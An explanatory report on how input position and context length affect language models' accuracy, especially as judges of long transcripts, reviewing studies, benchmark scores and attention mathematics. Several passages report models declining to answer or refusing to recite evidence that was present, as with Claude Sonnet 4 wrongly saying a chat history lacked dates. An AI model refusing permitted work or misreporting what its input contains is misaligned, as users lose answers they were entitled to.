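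They also moved the whole task, while Li and colleagues moved only the evidence and kept the question at the end. Moving the task would be like hiding the instruction to compare the two replies among a hundred other instructions in the airline's prompt. The result is a good reason to keep the judge's task at the end, but it doesn't show that a thinking judge with a clear task would miss the voucher exchange in the middle of a transcript.

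Thinking could protect a model from position effects by copying the key passage closer to the answer, but Zhang and colleagues found that this was rare in their task. With the problem in the middle of the input, DeepSeek-V3.2 restated it in 2 of 46 responses and Kimi k2.5 in 3 of 41. If models seldom copy the passage, copying can't explain much of any protection that thinking provides.

### Moving the right option in a multiple-choice test

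In a second experiment, Li and colleagues changed the position of the right answer. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects, and made "A" the right option for every question, then "B", "C" and "D". All the text is close together, so the result has more to do with a judge's order bias than with reading long input. The English test has about 14,000 questions, so chance would add less than a point to the spread in scores across the four positions.

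When the models had to give a letter straight away, the spread was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced these to 5.1, 2.7 and 1.5. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 3.6 either way. Models generally did best when the right option came first, and the curves weren't U-shaped, unlike in the document task.

Including worked examples in the prompt sometimes increased the spread. With five examples that gave only the answer letter, it rose to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suspect that some letters were more common than others in the examples, and that the models may have learned to prefer those letters. They consider the effect of examples on the largest models marginal, but with five examples that included reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a spread of 8.1 points, the highest of the eight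 models.

The results in other languages are harder to reconcile with the claim that large models are robust. These tests had 1,425 questions per language, and the models reasoned step by step. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese and 4.1 in Spanish. Its average across the four languages was 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-32B had a spread of only 2.6 points in Chinese but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 was the only model that stayed below 4 points in every language.

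Chance would contribute about two points at most to such a spread, so it can't explain the figure for GPT-5.2, and Li and colleagues don't explain it either. The cause may be a preference for a certain option, but the way the model wrote its answers could also have contributed, since an answer counted only if its letter matched exactly. LongChat had a similar problem when it wrote code instead of giving the value. Either cause would be a problem for someone who plans to use GPT-5.2 to judge Chinese text. Robustness in English, or on average over many models, is a poor substitute for testing a judge in the language of the material.

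### Length as a share of the window

All these tests fix the length of the input in tokens or documents. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured it as a share of the model's context window instead:

relative length = input length / context window

An input of 8,000 tokens fills an 8,000-token context window but only a sixteenth of a 128,000-token one. Veseli and colleagues suspected that this difference explained why some studies found a dip in performance when the evidence was in the middle and others didn't. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They used inputs of seven lengths, filling from 6 to 100 percent of each model's window, and placed the evidence first, in the middle or last.

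The evidence was a short story containing a few facts, such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie." Irrelevant text filled the rest of the input. Each story came with two yes-or-no questions. The retrieval question was about a fact stated in the text (is Julie younger than Julian?), and the reasoning question required the model to combine facts (is Samantha younger than Julian?). There were four sets of 100 stories.

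If *F*, *M* and *L* are the accuracies with the evidence first, in the middle and last, Veseli and colleagues define three measures:

- Primacy intensity = *F* − *M*
- Recency intensity = *L* − *M*
- Lost-in-the-middle intensity = (*F* − *M*) + (*L* − *M*) if both differences are positive, and 0 otherwise

For accuracies of 90, 75 and 85 percent, the primacy intensity is 15 points, the recency intensity 10 and the lost-in-the-middle intensity 25. Because the last measure can't fall below zero, chance inflates it, just as it inflates the position spread. With 100 questions and 80 percent accuracy, a model equally accurate at every position would still average between about 1.5 and 3.4 points, depending on how strongly the positions correlate (again this report's own calculation). But Veseli and colleagues found that the measure rises and then falls with length, which such a constant error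 can't explain.

The dip in accuracy for evidence in the middle was strongest when the input filled up to half of the context window. It was largest when the input filled about 25 percent of the window for reasoning and 38 percent for retrieval, and it faded once the input passed half. The advantage for evidence at the end grew until the input filled half the window and then held steady, while the advantage for evidence at the start shrank sharply beyond that length. When the input filled the whole window, some models were most accurate with the evidence at the end, less accurate with it in the middle and least accurate with it at the start.

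The dip disappeared because accuracy at the start fell below accuracy in the middle, so its absence doesn't show that the newer models handle long inputs better. A user who moved the key passage to the start of the prompt because of the 2023 results would have got less accurate answers than one who left it in the middle. A smaller check with questions about Wikipedia pages gave similar results, so the pattern isn't limited to the artificial stories.

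Veseli and colleagues also argue that position affects reasoning mostly through retrieval, so a model reasons badly about the middle of the input because it fails to find the facts there. Llama-3.3-70B got 74 percent of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 35 percent when it hadn't. With correct retrieval, accuracy also varied much less between positions, and for some models it barely changed.

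The idea is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out another explanation. Guessing at yes-or-no questions gives 50 percent, so a score of 35 percent means the model was doing something other than guessing. In the examples that Veseli and colleagues print, both questions in a pair have the same right answer. A model that says "no" whenever it can't find the facts would therefore get both right or both wrong, and the two scores would be correlated even if the model never reasoned. Pairs with opposite answers would have been a better test.

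### Whether relative length explains the disagreements

Veseli and colleagues believe their result reconciles the earlier studies. Those that found a dip used short inputs, and those that found none used more than 100,000 tokens, which filled most of the context window.

Some evidence supports part of this. Ma and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, an older model with a window of about 4,000 tokens, on prompts that filled roughly 80 to 90 percent of it, and sorted the prompts into three groups by length. In the shortest group, the model did 5 to 7 points better with the answer in the first document than in the last, depending on the wording of the prompt. With the standard 2023 prompt, that lead shrank by 24 points per 1,000 tokens, or about 10 points between the shortest and longest groups. Primacy therefore seems to weaken near the limit of this model's window. Accuracy still dipped between the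 first and last documents, from 62.8 percent with the answer in the first to 51.3 in the fifteenth, before rising to 63.5 in the last.

The 2023 data fit the half-window rule less well. Prompts with 20 passages filled about 70 percent of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window of roughly 4,000 tokens. The dip should have been fading at that length, but Liu and colleagues found the 22-point spread there. The same prompts filled well under half the window of the 16,000-token version, yet its scores were nearly identical to the standard version's at every position. If relative length were the main cause, the two curves should have differed.

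A second difficulty is that some newer models show no dip at any length. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, Max McKinnon of Google added 20 invented exchanges to scripts from the television series *Friends*, such as one about Monica's favourite ice cream, and asked 26 questions about them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, answered all 26 correctly at each of seven lengths, from 13 to 92 percent of its million-token window. The half-window rule predicts a dip at the shorter of these lengths. However, the facts were easy to find because nothing else in the scripts could be confused with them.

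Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested four models in the same way up to the limits of their windows. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text from Balzac's novels at ten depths and ten lengths, and gave each model a quiz of 30 questions. Some questions asked for a stated fact and others required an inference. The four models behaved in three different ways:

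- Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 128,000, found stated facts almost perfectly at every depth.
- GPT-5-mini, with 272,000 tokens, dropped to about 80 percent when the facts were halfway through.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, tested up to 175,000 tokens, had a clear U. On questions that required an inference, it fell to nearly 50 percent in the middle.

These curves average over all lengths, so they don't test the half-window rule directly. A more detailed result for GPT-5-mini does, and it conflicts with the rule. When the prompt instructed the model to admit if the answer wasn't in the text, it failed most often on facts in the middle and later parts of inputs that filled more than 60 percent of its window. Veseli and colleagues would have expected the most failures at the start of inputs that long. At full length, the added instruction also lowered the model's accuracy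 on stated facts from 89 to 72 percent, because it responded that it didn't know when the facts were there. Many judge prompts contain a similar instruction not to invent evidence.

Relative length is probably one of several influences, and a stronger one for the older open models that Veseli and colleagues tested than for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difficulty of picking out the evidence explains more of the disagreement. Recent models tend to show flat curves when the evidence is a unique fact or the other documents are random, but some still show large differences between positions when the other documents closely resemble the evidence.

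The middle isn't always the weak spot either. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), where models located a target in a transcript, accuracy was lowest in the last third. Small models caused most of that drop, and GPT-5 and Gemini Pro lost only a little. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test with long documents, found the usual dip in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence. *MGAL* suggests that the models relied on repeated words and connectives there, so it doesn't treat the peak as evidence of better reading. A tester who expected a U-shaped curve and tried only the start, middle and end could misjudge both cases.

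There is little public evidence of how position affects the largest models with million-token windows. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives results at that length on MRCR, a test in which the model must return one particular item from a long conversation containing several similar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 83.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.3. The similar items make the test harder, but each model gets only one overall score. A score of 83.5 could mean a moderate error rate throughout the input or a serious weakness in one part of it. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results that the developers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 had published by May 2026, and found none from seven well-known families of long-input tests, including the main ones that vary position.

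## Experiments that change only the length

A model's score on million-token prompts doesn't show how many of its errors come from the length. To find out, a tester has to ask the same questions in a short prompt and a long one and keep everything else the same. Most tests of long input don't allow that comparison. In OpenAI's GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a network, and the model has to find which points can be reached from a given start. A longer prompt means a larger network, so the model has more steps to carry out and more text to read. RULER, a widely used set of 13 tasks, lengthens its question-answering prompts with extra passages from the same dataset, and each one gives the model another chance to pick the wrong passage.

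Padding that leaves the answer unchanged can still make the task harder. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes a test called Latent List, in which the model has to work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Accuracy fell more when the padding was operations that cancel each other out than when it was print statements. The final list is the same in both cases, but the model has to follow the extra operations to find that they cancel.

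Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, made the padding emptier in stages, until the model could no longer use it at all.

### Essays between the evidence and the question

Du and colleagues took short problems that models usually solve and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. The 2023 results suggested that models would find the evidence most easily at the start. The layout also resembles a long chat in which the user asks about something from the beginning.

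They used four tasks:

- Variable sums: the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K: the evidence is a school maths problem with worked steps, and the question asks for the result.
- MMLU: the evidence describes a problem, and the question comes with four options.
- HumanEval: the evidence describes a function, and the model has to write the code for it.

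The main experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B with a context window of 128,000 tokens and Mistral-7B with a context window of 32,000. The first filler text came from essays by the investor Paul Graham. Llama's accuracy on variable sums fell from 96 percent without filler to 37 percent with 7,500 tokens of essays and 11 percent with 30,000.

Llama's accuracy does not seem to have fallen only because it failed to find the information it needed. Du and colleagues separately asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted only perfect copies. Llama copied 97 percent of the MMLU problems perfectly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, yet its accuracy on them fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent. On variable sums, its share of perfect copies fell by 17 points and its accuracy by 85.

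"Perfect retrieval" slightly overstates this result. With 30,000 tokens of essays, which brought the prompt close to the limit of Mistral's context window, Mistral's share of perfect copies on MMLU fell by 28.9 points. That was more than its accuracy fell, so failed retrieval could explain the lost accuracy. The copying test also used a separate prompt, and a model that can copy a passage when told to may still not use it when given a different task.

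One example does show a failure after retrieval. In the problem, *x*1 is 100, *x*2 equals *x*1 and *x*3 equals *x*2 + 46, and the model has to find *x*3. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, it repeated all the conditions correctly and worked out that *x*2 is 100. It then wrote that it couldn't determine *x*3 because it didn't have the value of *x*2.

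### Blank space, masked text and evidence next to the question

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Next, they masked the filler by changing the attention step so that no token could attend to it. The model then worked from the same text as in the short prompt, but the positional encoding still placed the question up to 30,000 tokens after the evidence. In another version, they moved the blank space to the start of the prompt, so the evidence came right before the question.

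These are the percentage points lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays in between | Blank space in between | Masked tokens in between | Blank space before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
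| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

The first column comes from the runs with essays. Each loss is relative to the score without filler in the same set of runs, and that score differed a little between sets.

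Accuracy fell by an average of about 41 points with essays, 24 with blank space, 26 with masked tokens and 14 with the evidence next to the question. The filler's content therefore matters a lot, even when it is unrelated to the task. But accuracy fell in every case, even when the model had no extra text to draw on.

The last two columns measure different effects. With masked tokens, the loss has to come from the distance between the evidence and the question. Both models use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on distance, and Du and colleagues suspect that training left the models poorly prepared for large distances. With the blank space before the evidence, that distance is the same as in the short prompt, so the loss must come mainly from the blank tokens, each of which takes a share of the attention weights. "Length alone" therefore covers at least two causes. Masked tokens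 placed before the evidence would have been a useful control, since neither cause would apply and the loss should almost disappear.

Individual figures are less certain than the pattern. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. The variable-sum scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems and a standard error of up to five points. With masked tokens, Llama's loss on this task was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000. Mistral's GSM8K scores with blank space in between are all even numbers, as a test with 50 questions would produce, so its 30-point loss is among the least certain in the table.

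The MMLU results are the most relevant to judges, because the prompt asked for only the number of the right option, much as the airline's prompt asks for a single letter. Llama lost roughly 20 points on MMLU with every kind of filler. When the filler was blank or masked tokens, more than half of the loss came within the first 3,750 tokens, which is less than a tenth of the length of the airline's transcript.

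### Smaller losses in commercial models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with blank space between the evidence and the question. These are the changes in accuracy with 30,000 blank tokens, in percentage points:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 0.0 | unclear | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| MMLU | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

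In the published table, Claude's scores on variable sums match its scores on HumanEval at all four lengths, starting at 90.2 percent, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. The scores fit HumanEval, where 148 correct answers out of 164 problems make 90.2 percent. The other models' scores on variable sums are all whole percentages, so Claude's real result on that task is probably missing. It is also unclear which Claude model was tested, because it is "Claude-3.5" in the table and "Claude-3.7-Sonnet" in the text.

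Claude's loss of 67.6 points on MMLU leaves it at 14.6 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model that simply couldn't use the evidence should have done better than that, so the loss probably has another cause. Claude may have declined to answer or answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

Without those two results, the changes range from a 6.2-point gain to a 7.0-point loss. GPT-4o and Gemini added up the variables perfectly at every length, while Llama lost 48 points with the same filler. Du and colleagues didn't run the copying test on the commercial models because those models sometimes refused to recite the evidence from a long prompt. Their small losses could therefore still be retrieval failures.

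### Reciting the evidence and starting afresh

A short second prompt might help a model that can copy the evidence from a long prompt but has trouble using it there. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant parts of the input, then answer from a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, the long text stays in the prompt while the model works out its answer.

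They tried this with Mistral on GSM8K, with essays as filler. Accuracy in percent was:

| Tokens of essays | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Recite, then answer from a new prompt | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

At the longest length, reciting raised accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, because reciting also added 5.6 points when the prompt had no filler. Still, the drop in accuracy from the shortest to the longest prompts shrank from about 35 points to fewer than 10.

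Reciting helped GPT-4o less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, where it added zero to four points. On the harder task, accuracy fell from 71.2 percent at 4,000 tokens to 63.2 percent at 128,000 when GPT-4o answered directly, and from 73.2 to 65.4 percent when it recited first. Reciting therefore left the effect of length almost unchanged, probably because longer RULER prompts contain more passages to choose from, and a wrong choice when reciting carries over to the answer.

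The main weakness of the method is that it depends on the model retrieving the right passages. Du and colleagues note that when open models failed to do so on RULER, they did worse with reciting than without it. In the airline's case, the model could first be prompted to quote every message about how the customer paid, then to give a verdict based on those quotes. If it leaves out the voucher message in the first step, the second prompt won't include it. The method suits material where the evidence is easy to recognise, and the quotes need enough context to include any later correction.

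### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma tested more and newer models than Du and colleagues did, using text that looked more like real input. The 18 models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers believe that short, well-chosen prompts work better than long ones. However, it published its code, and its test with shuffled text produced a result that doesn't follow from that belief.

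Most of the experiments were variations on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides a sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Chroma used research papers and Paul Graham essays as haystacks, with eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Each length was tested with all 11 positions, so a drop in average accuracy at longer lengths couldn't come from worse needle positions.

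The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question in wording and meaning. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Chroma wrote eight needles for each haystack, all of which answered the question. It measured the resemblance with embedding models, which turn texts into vectors that can be compared by the angle between them. For the essay haystack, the needles' similarity to the question, averaged over five embedding models, ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

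With short inputs, the better models found even the needles that least resembled the question. As the input grew, accuracy on those needles fell faster than on the others. The needle and the question were the same at every length, so a harder pair can't explain the drop. The same could happen to a judge, since the airline's rubric is worded in terms of refunds and forms of payment, while the customer may only have mentioned "that voucher from last spring".

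Chroma saw no notable difference between the 11 positions in this experiment. Length can evidently have an effect separate from position, making a model worse at finding a sentence wherever it appears in the text. But the needle had little competition, and newer models generally perform about equally well at every position under that condition.

The second experiment added distractors. The needle was now a sentence giving the classmate's best tip, which was to write every week. Each distractor changed one detail, for example by attributing the tip to a professor or calling it the worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it more than others, and these differences grew with input length. The Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a distractor's answer with confidence. A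 judge that has to return a letter can't reply that it found no answer.

In another test, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with the coherent essays. This is surprising because a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. Chroma has no explanation for the result. Someone who tests a judge by padding a prompt with random sentences will therefore probably overestimate how well the judge would do on a real conversation of the same length.

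Models were not consistently better or worse at finding needles that resembled the haystack. In the essays, they found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing. In the research papers, they found both kinds about equally well. Chroma notes that two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

### Chat histories and repeated words

The most realistic experiment used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. After removing ambiguous questions, Chroma had 306 prompts averaging about 113,000 tokens. It compared them with versions of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts of each history.

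All the models did much better with the short versions. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer. When asked about the tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. Thinking improved the results for both versions but didn't close the gap.

This comparison shows how much a user could gain from perfect selection, but it changes more than the length. In the long version, the model has to find the relevant messages and sometimes tell them apart from similar ones, which someone has already done for it in the short version. By the standard of Du and colleagues, the comparison measures the combined effect of length, retrieval and distractors. The airline may want to know that combined effect, since its judge would have to deal with all three.

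In the last experiment, models had to copy a series of 25 to 10,000 words that were all the same except for one, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". All the models got worse as the series grew. Some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce text that wasn't in the input. The output grew with the input, so the errors may come from writing long texts rather than reading them. Position also had an effect, as the models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early in the series. Chroma's finding of no notable position effect therefore applies to its needle test but not to all its experiments.

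### Why simple needle tests stopped being useful

Developers liked the original needle test because it is easy to run at any length. But the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can succeed by matching words. The needle also differs in topic from the text around it, and a single sentence contains the whole answer. Many models now score close to 100 percent, and the test can't rank them, though it can still identify models that fail.

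NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the words that the needle and the question share. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma notes that results on NoLiMa fall significantly as the input grows, but also that 72.4 percent of its needle-question pairs depend on outside knowledge like this. A wrong answer can therefore mean that the model missed the sentence or that it didn't make the connection.

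MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the test in DeepSeek's report, uses several needles that match the request equally well. In its artificial conversations, a user asks for many pieces of writing, sometimes several times in the same words. At the end, the user might ask for the sixth riddle about cars, with a random string of letters in front of it. To find the right riddle, the model has to keep track of their order.

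The scoring needs some care. If the random string is missing, the response gets zero. Otherwise, as Mai and Attia explain, software compares it with the right text and gives a score between 0 and 1:

score = 2*M* / *T*

Here *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. Two riddles about cars share some phrases and many letters, so a model that returns the wrong one still scores above zero, and a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were right.

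Mai and Attia used MRCR as one of five tasks in the HELM Long Context leaderboard of September 2025. They drew 100 examples per task, with inputs of up to 128,000 words, or roughly 170,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the eleven models in their results table, 0.588. It correctly answered 97 percent of multiple-choice questions about novels, 88 percent of questions that needed one passage and 70 percent of those that needed several. On MRCR it scored only 0.214, and the highest score was 0.256, from Writer's Palmyra X5.

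The average means little in absolute terms. One task, summarising a novel, was scored by how many words the summary shared with a reference summary. No model got above 0.18 on it, which pulled every average down. The leaderboard also has no scores for the same tasks with short inputs, so it can't be used to measure the effect of length. Its ranking was close to that of the same group's general leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it may have measured general ability more than skill with long text.

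### Scores at up to a million tokens in 2026

Since then, MRCR scores have risen steeply. Developers now mostly report a second version of the test with eight competing items. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected results from developers and from an independent leaderboard, Context Arena. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to coding models, published a similar collection, and OpenAI gave its own figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are scores in percent for inputs at or near a million tokens:

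| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 | CodingFleet |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.6 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
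| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | OpenAI |

Small differences in this table don't mean much, because the testers used different settings. DeepSeek's technical report lists a score for Claude Opus 4.6 17 points higher than the one here. But different settings are unlikely to explain the gap between 16 and 96 percent.

Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6, and All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* also describes a decline in finding several needles in long input. CodingFleet attributes the decline to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. If so, the model may have declined to answer more often, which MRCR scores as zero. A company that replaces its judge with the next version of the same model therefore can't assume that the new one will handle long transcripts as well.

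OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring the effect of length, because they cover two ranges of length with the same number of competing items. When inputs grew from 256,000–512,000 tokens to 512,000–1 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell 17.7 points, from 91.5 to 73.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra's fell 3.7 points, from 100 to 96.3 percent. Most of the length effect on this task disappeared from one model to the next.

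Length may still affect the best models. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, and a company that runs thousands of verdicts may choose a lower level to save money. MRCR also rewards a strategy that judges can't always use. A thinking model can list the riddles about cars, count to the sixth and copy it, because the request says exactly what to look for. A judge often has to recognise that a message matters even though nothing in the rubric resembles it, and Chroma found the steepest losses under that condition. Nobody seems to have publicly repeated Chroma's or Du and colleagues' experiments on the models of late 2026.

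The other published scores are harder to interpret. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has one test, ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3 percent for Fable 5, in sessions that ran up to the full million tokens. Anthropic reasonably argues that this is close to practical use. But sessions probably run longer when the program is harder to rebuild, so the score mixes the effects of length and difficulty.

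GraphWalks gives some idea of how much a task's difficulty can affect scores. According to Agentpedia, a site that reviews models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the main GraphWalks task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On an easier task, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given point, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens. At that length, the model scored about 18 points lower when it had to follow several steps, a larger difference than the 12-point drop on the main task between the two lengths.

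Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists an independent test score of 81 percent for GPT-6 Astra on questions that require reasoning over long documents. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 84.5 percent for the company's new model on AA-LCR, a test of this kind. The same model has a window of four million tokens and scored 92.6 percent on RULER at that length. These are high scores for inputs that no model could have accepted a few years ago. Measuring the effect of length would require the same models' scores on short versions of the same questions, because the models would get some of the questions wrong at any length.

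## Mathematical accounts of why position matters

Experiments can show that accuracy depends on where the evidence is without showing which part of the model is responsible. Liu and colleagues compared architectures, and their results suggested that the causal mask was responsible but didn't prove it. Since 2025, several researchers have instead calculated from the transformer's design how much each position in the input can contribute to the next word. Others argue that the training objective matters at least as much as the design.

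### Why attention alone favours the first token

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues treat attention as a network of routes. Under a causal mask, information can go from a token to itself or to any later token, one step per layer. Information from an early token can reach the last one by many routes, some direct and some through tokens in between. Information from the last token has only one route because it must stay there in every layer.

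Each layer's attention weights can be written as a table with one row per token. Row *i* lists how much token *i* draws on each token it can see, and its entries add up to one. Multiplying the tables of all the layers adds up the routes and gives the cumulative weights. The last row of the product matters most, because the next word depends on the last token's vector. Each entry in that row is an input token's influence, the share of the final vector that traces back to that token.

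Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone, the first token's influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. For any later token *j*,

influence of token *j* after *t* layers ≤ *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)ᵗ

Here *C* is a constant below 1, and *ε* is a positive lower limit on the weight that any visible token receives. Every layer therefore shifts some influence to earlier tokens, and the mask prevents it from shifting back. The first token can attend only to itself, so it loses none of the influence it receives.

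This may explain attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the attention although they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the input. Earlier experiments had found that it stays there even when each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. When every token can attend to the first few tokens, all of those become sinks. Wu and colleagues show that, in both cases, influence should gather at the tokens that become sinks.

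A positional encoding that favours nearby tokens works against this pull. One such scheme, the decay mask, lowers the attention score by *m* for each token of distance. After *t* layers, the influence of a token *x* places before the end is, up to constant factors,

(number of routes) × exp(−*mx*)

The number of routes grows with distance while the second factor shrinks, so influence peaks at a distance of about *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1), where *t* is the number of layers. With 24 layers and *m* = 0.8, the value in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the peak is about 20 tokens before the end. Adding layers moves it towards the start. But the formula has only one peak, so it can produce a slope or a hump but not a U-shaped curve.

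### Four tokens and two layers

Wu and colleagues' theorem leaves out residual connections. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) and *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) include them.

Chowdhury's version is simple enough to work out by hand. In an untrained model the weights are random, so no token matches any other especially well, and each token spreads its attention about evenly over itself and the tokens before it. For four tokens, this gives the table *M*:

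| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | From token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After one layer, all four tokens have the same influence on the last one. In the second layer, token 4 again takes a quarter of each vector, but all four vectors now contain some of token 1. Its influence is

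1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.521

Token 4 is present only in its own vector, so its influence is 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.063. The last row of *M*² is 0.521, 0.271, 0.146, 0.063, so influence declines steadily from the first token to the last.

With a residual connection, each layer keeps part of the old vector and mixes in the result of attention:

*N* = (1 − *α*)*I* + *αM*

The table *I* leaves every vector unchanged, and *α* is the weight of attention. If *α* is one half, two layers give *N*² = ¼*I* + ½*M* + ¼*M*². Token 4 now gets 0.25 from the route that skips attention in both layers, 0.125 from the routes that use it once and 0.016 from the route that uses it twice. These add up to 0.391, and the curve is now U-shaped.

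The same calculation for more layers shows how fragile the right-hand side is:

| Layers | Weight of attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.491 | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.153 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 0.793 | 0.136 | 0.047 | 0.023 |

By the eighth layer, the U shape has disappeared and most of the influence is at the first token. If attention has a weight of only one eighth in each of the eight layers, the last token has an influence of 0.455 and the U shape returns. Whether the end of the input stays influential therefore depends on the number of layers and how much each layer mixes the tokens.

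For *H* layers and *L* tokens, the general formula is

*N*ᴴ = Σ (*H* choose *r*) *α*ʳ (1 − *α*)ᴴ⁻ʳ *M*ʳ, summed over *r* from 0 to *H*

Each term covers the routes that use attention in *r* layers and skip it in the others. Chowdhury also gives a formula for the last row of *M*ʳ (for *r* of at least 1):

influence of token *j* = (*L* − 1 choose *j* − 1) × Σ (−1)ᵏ (*L* − *j* choose *k*) / (*j* + *k*)ʳ, summed over *k* from 0 to *L* − *j*

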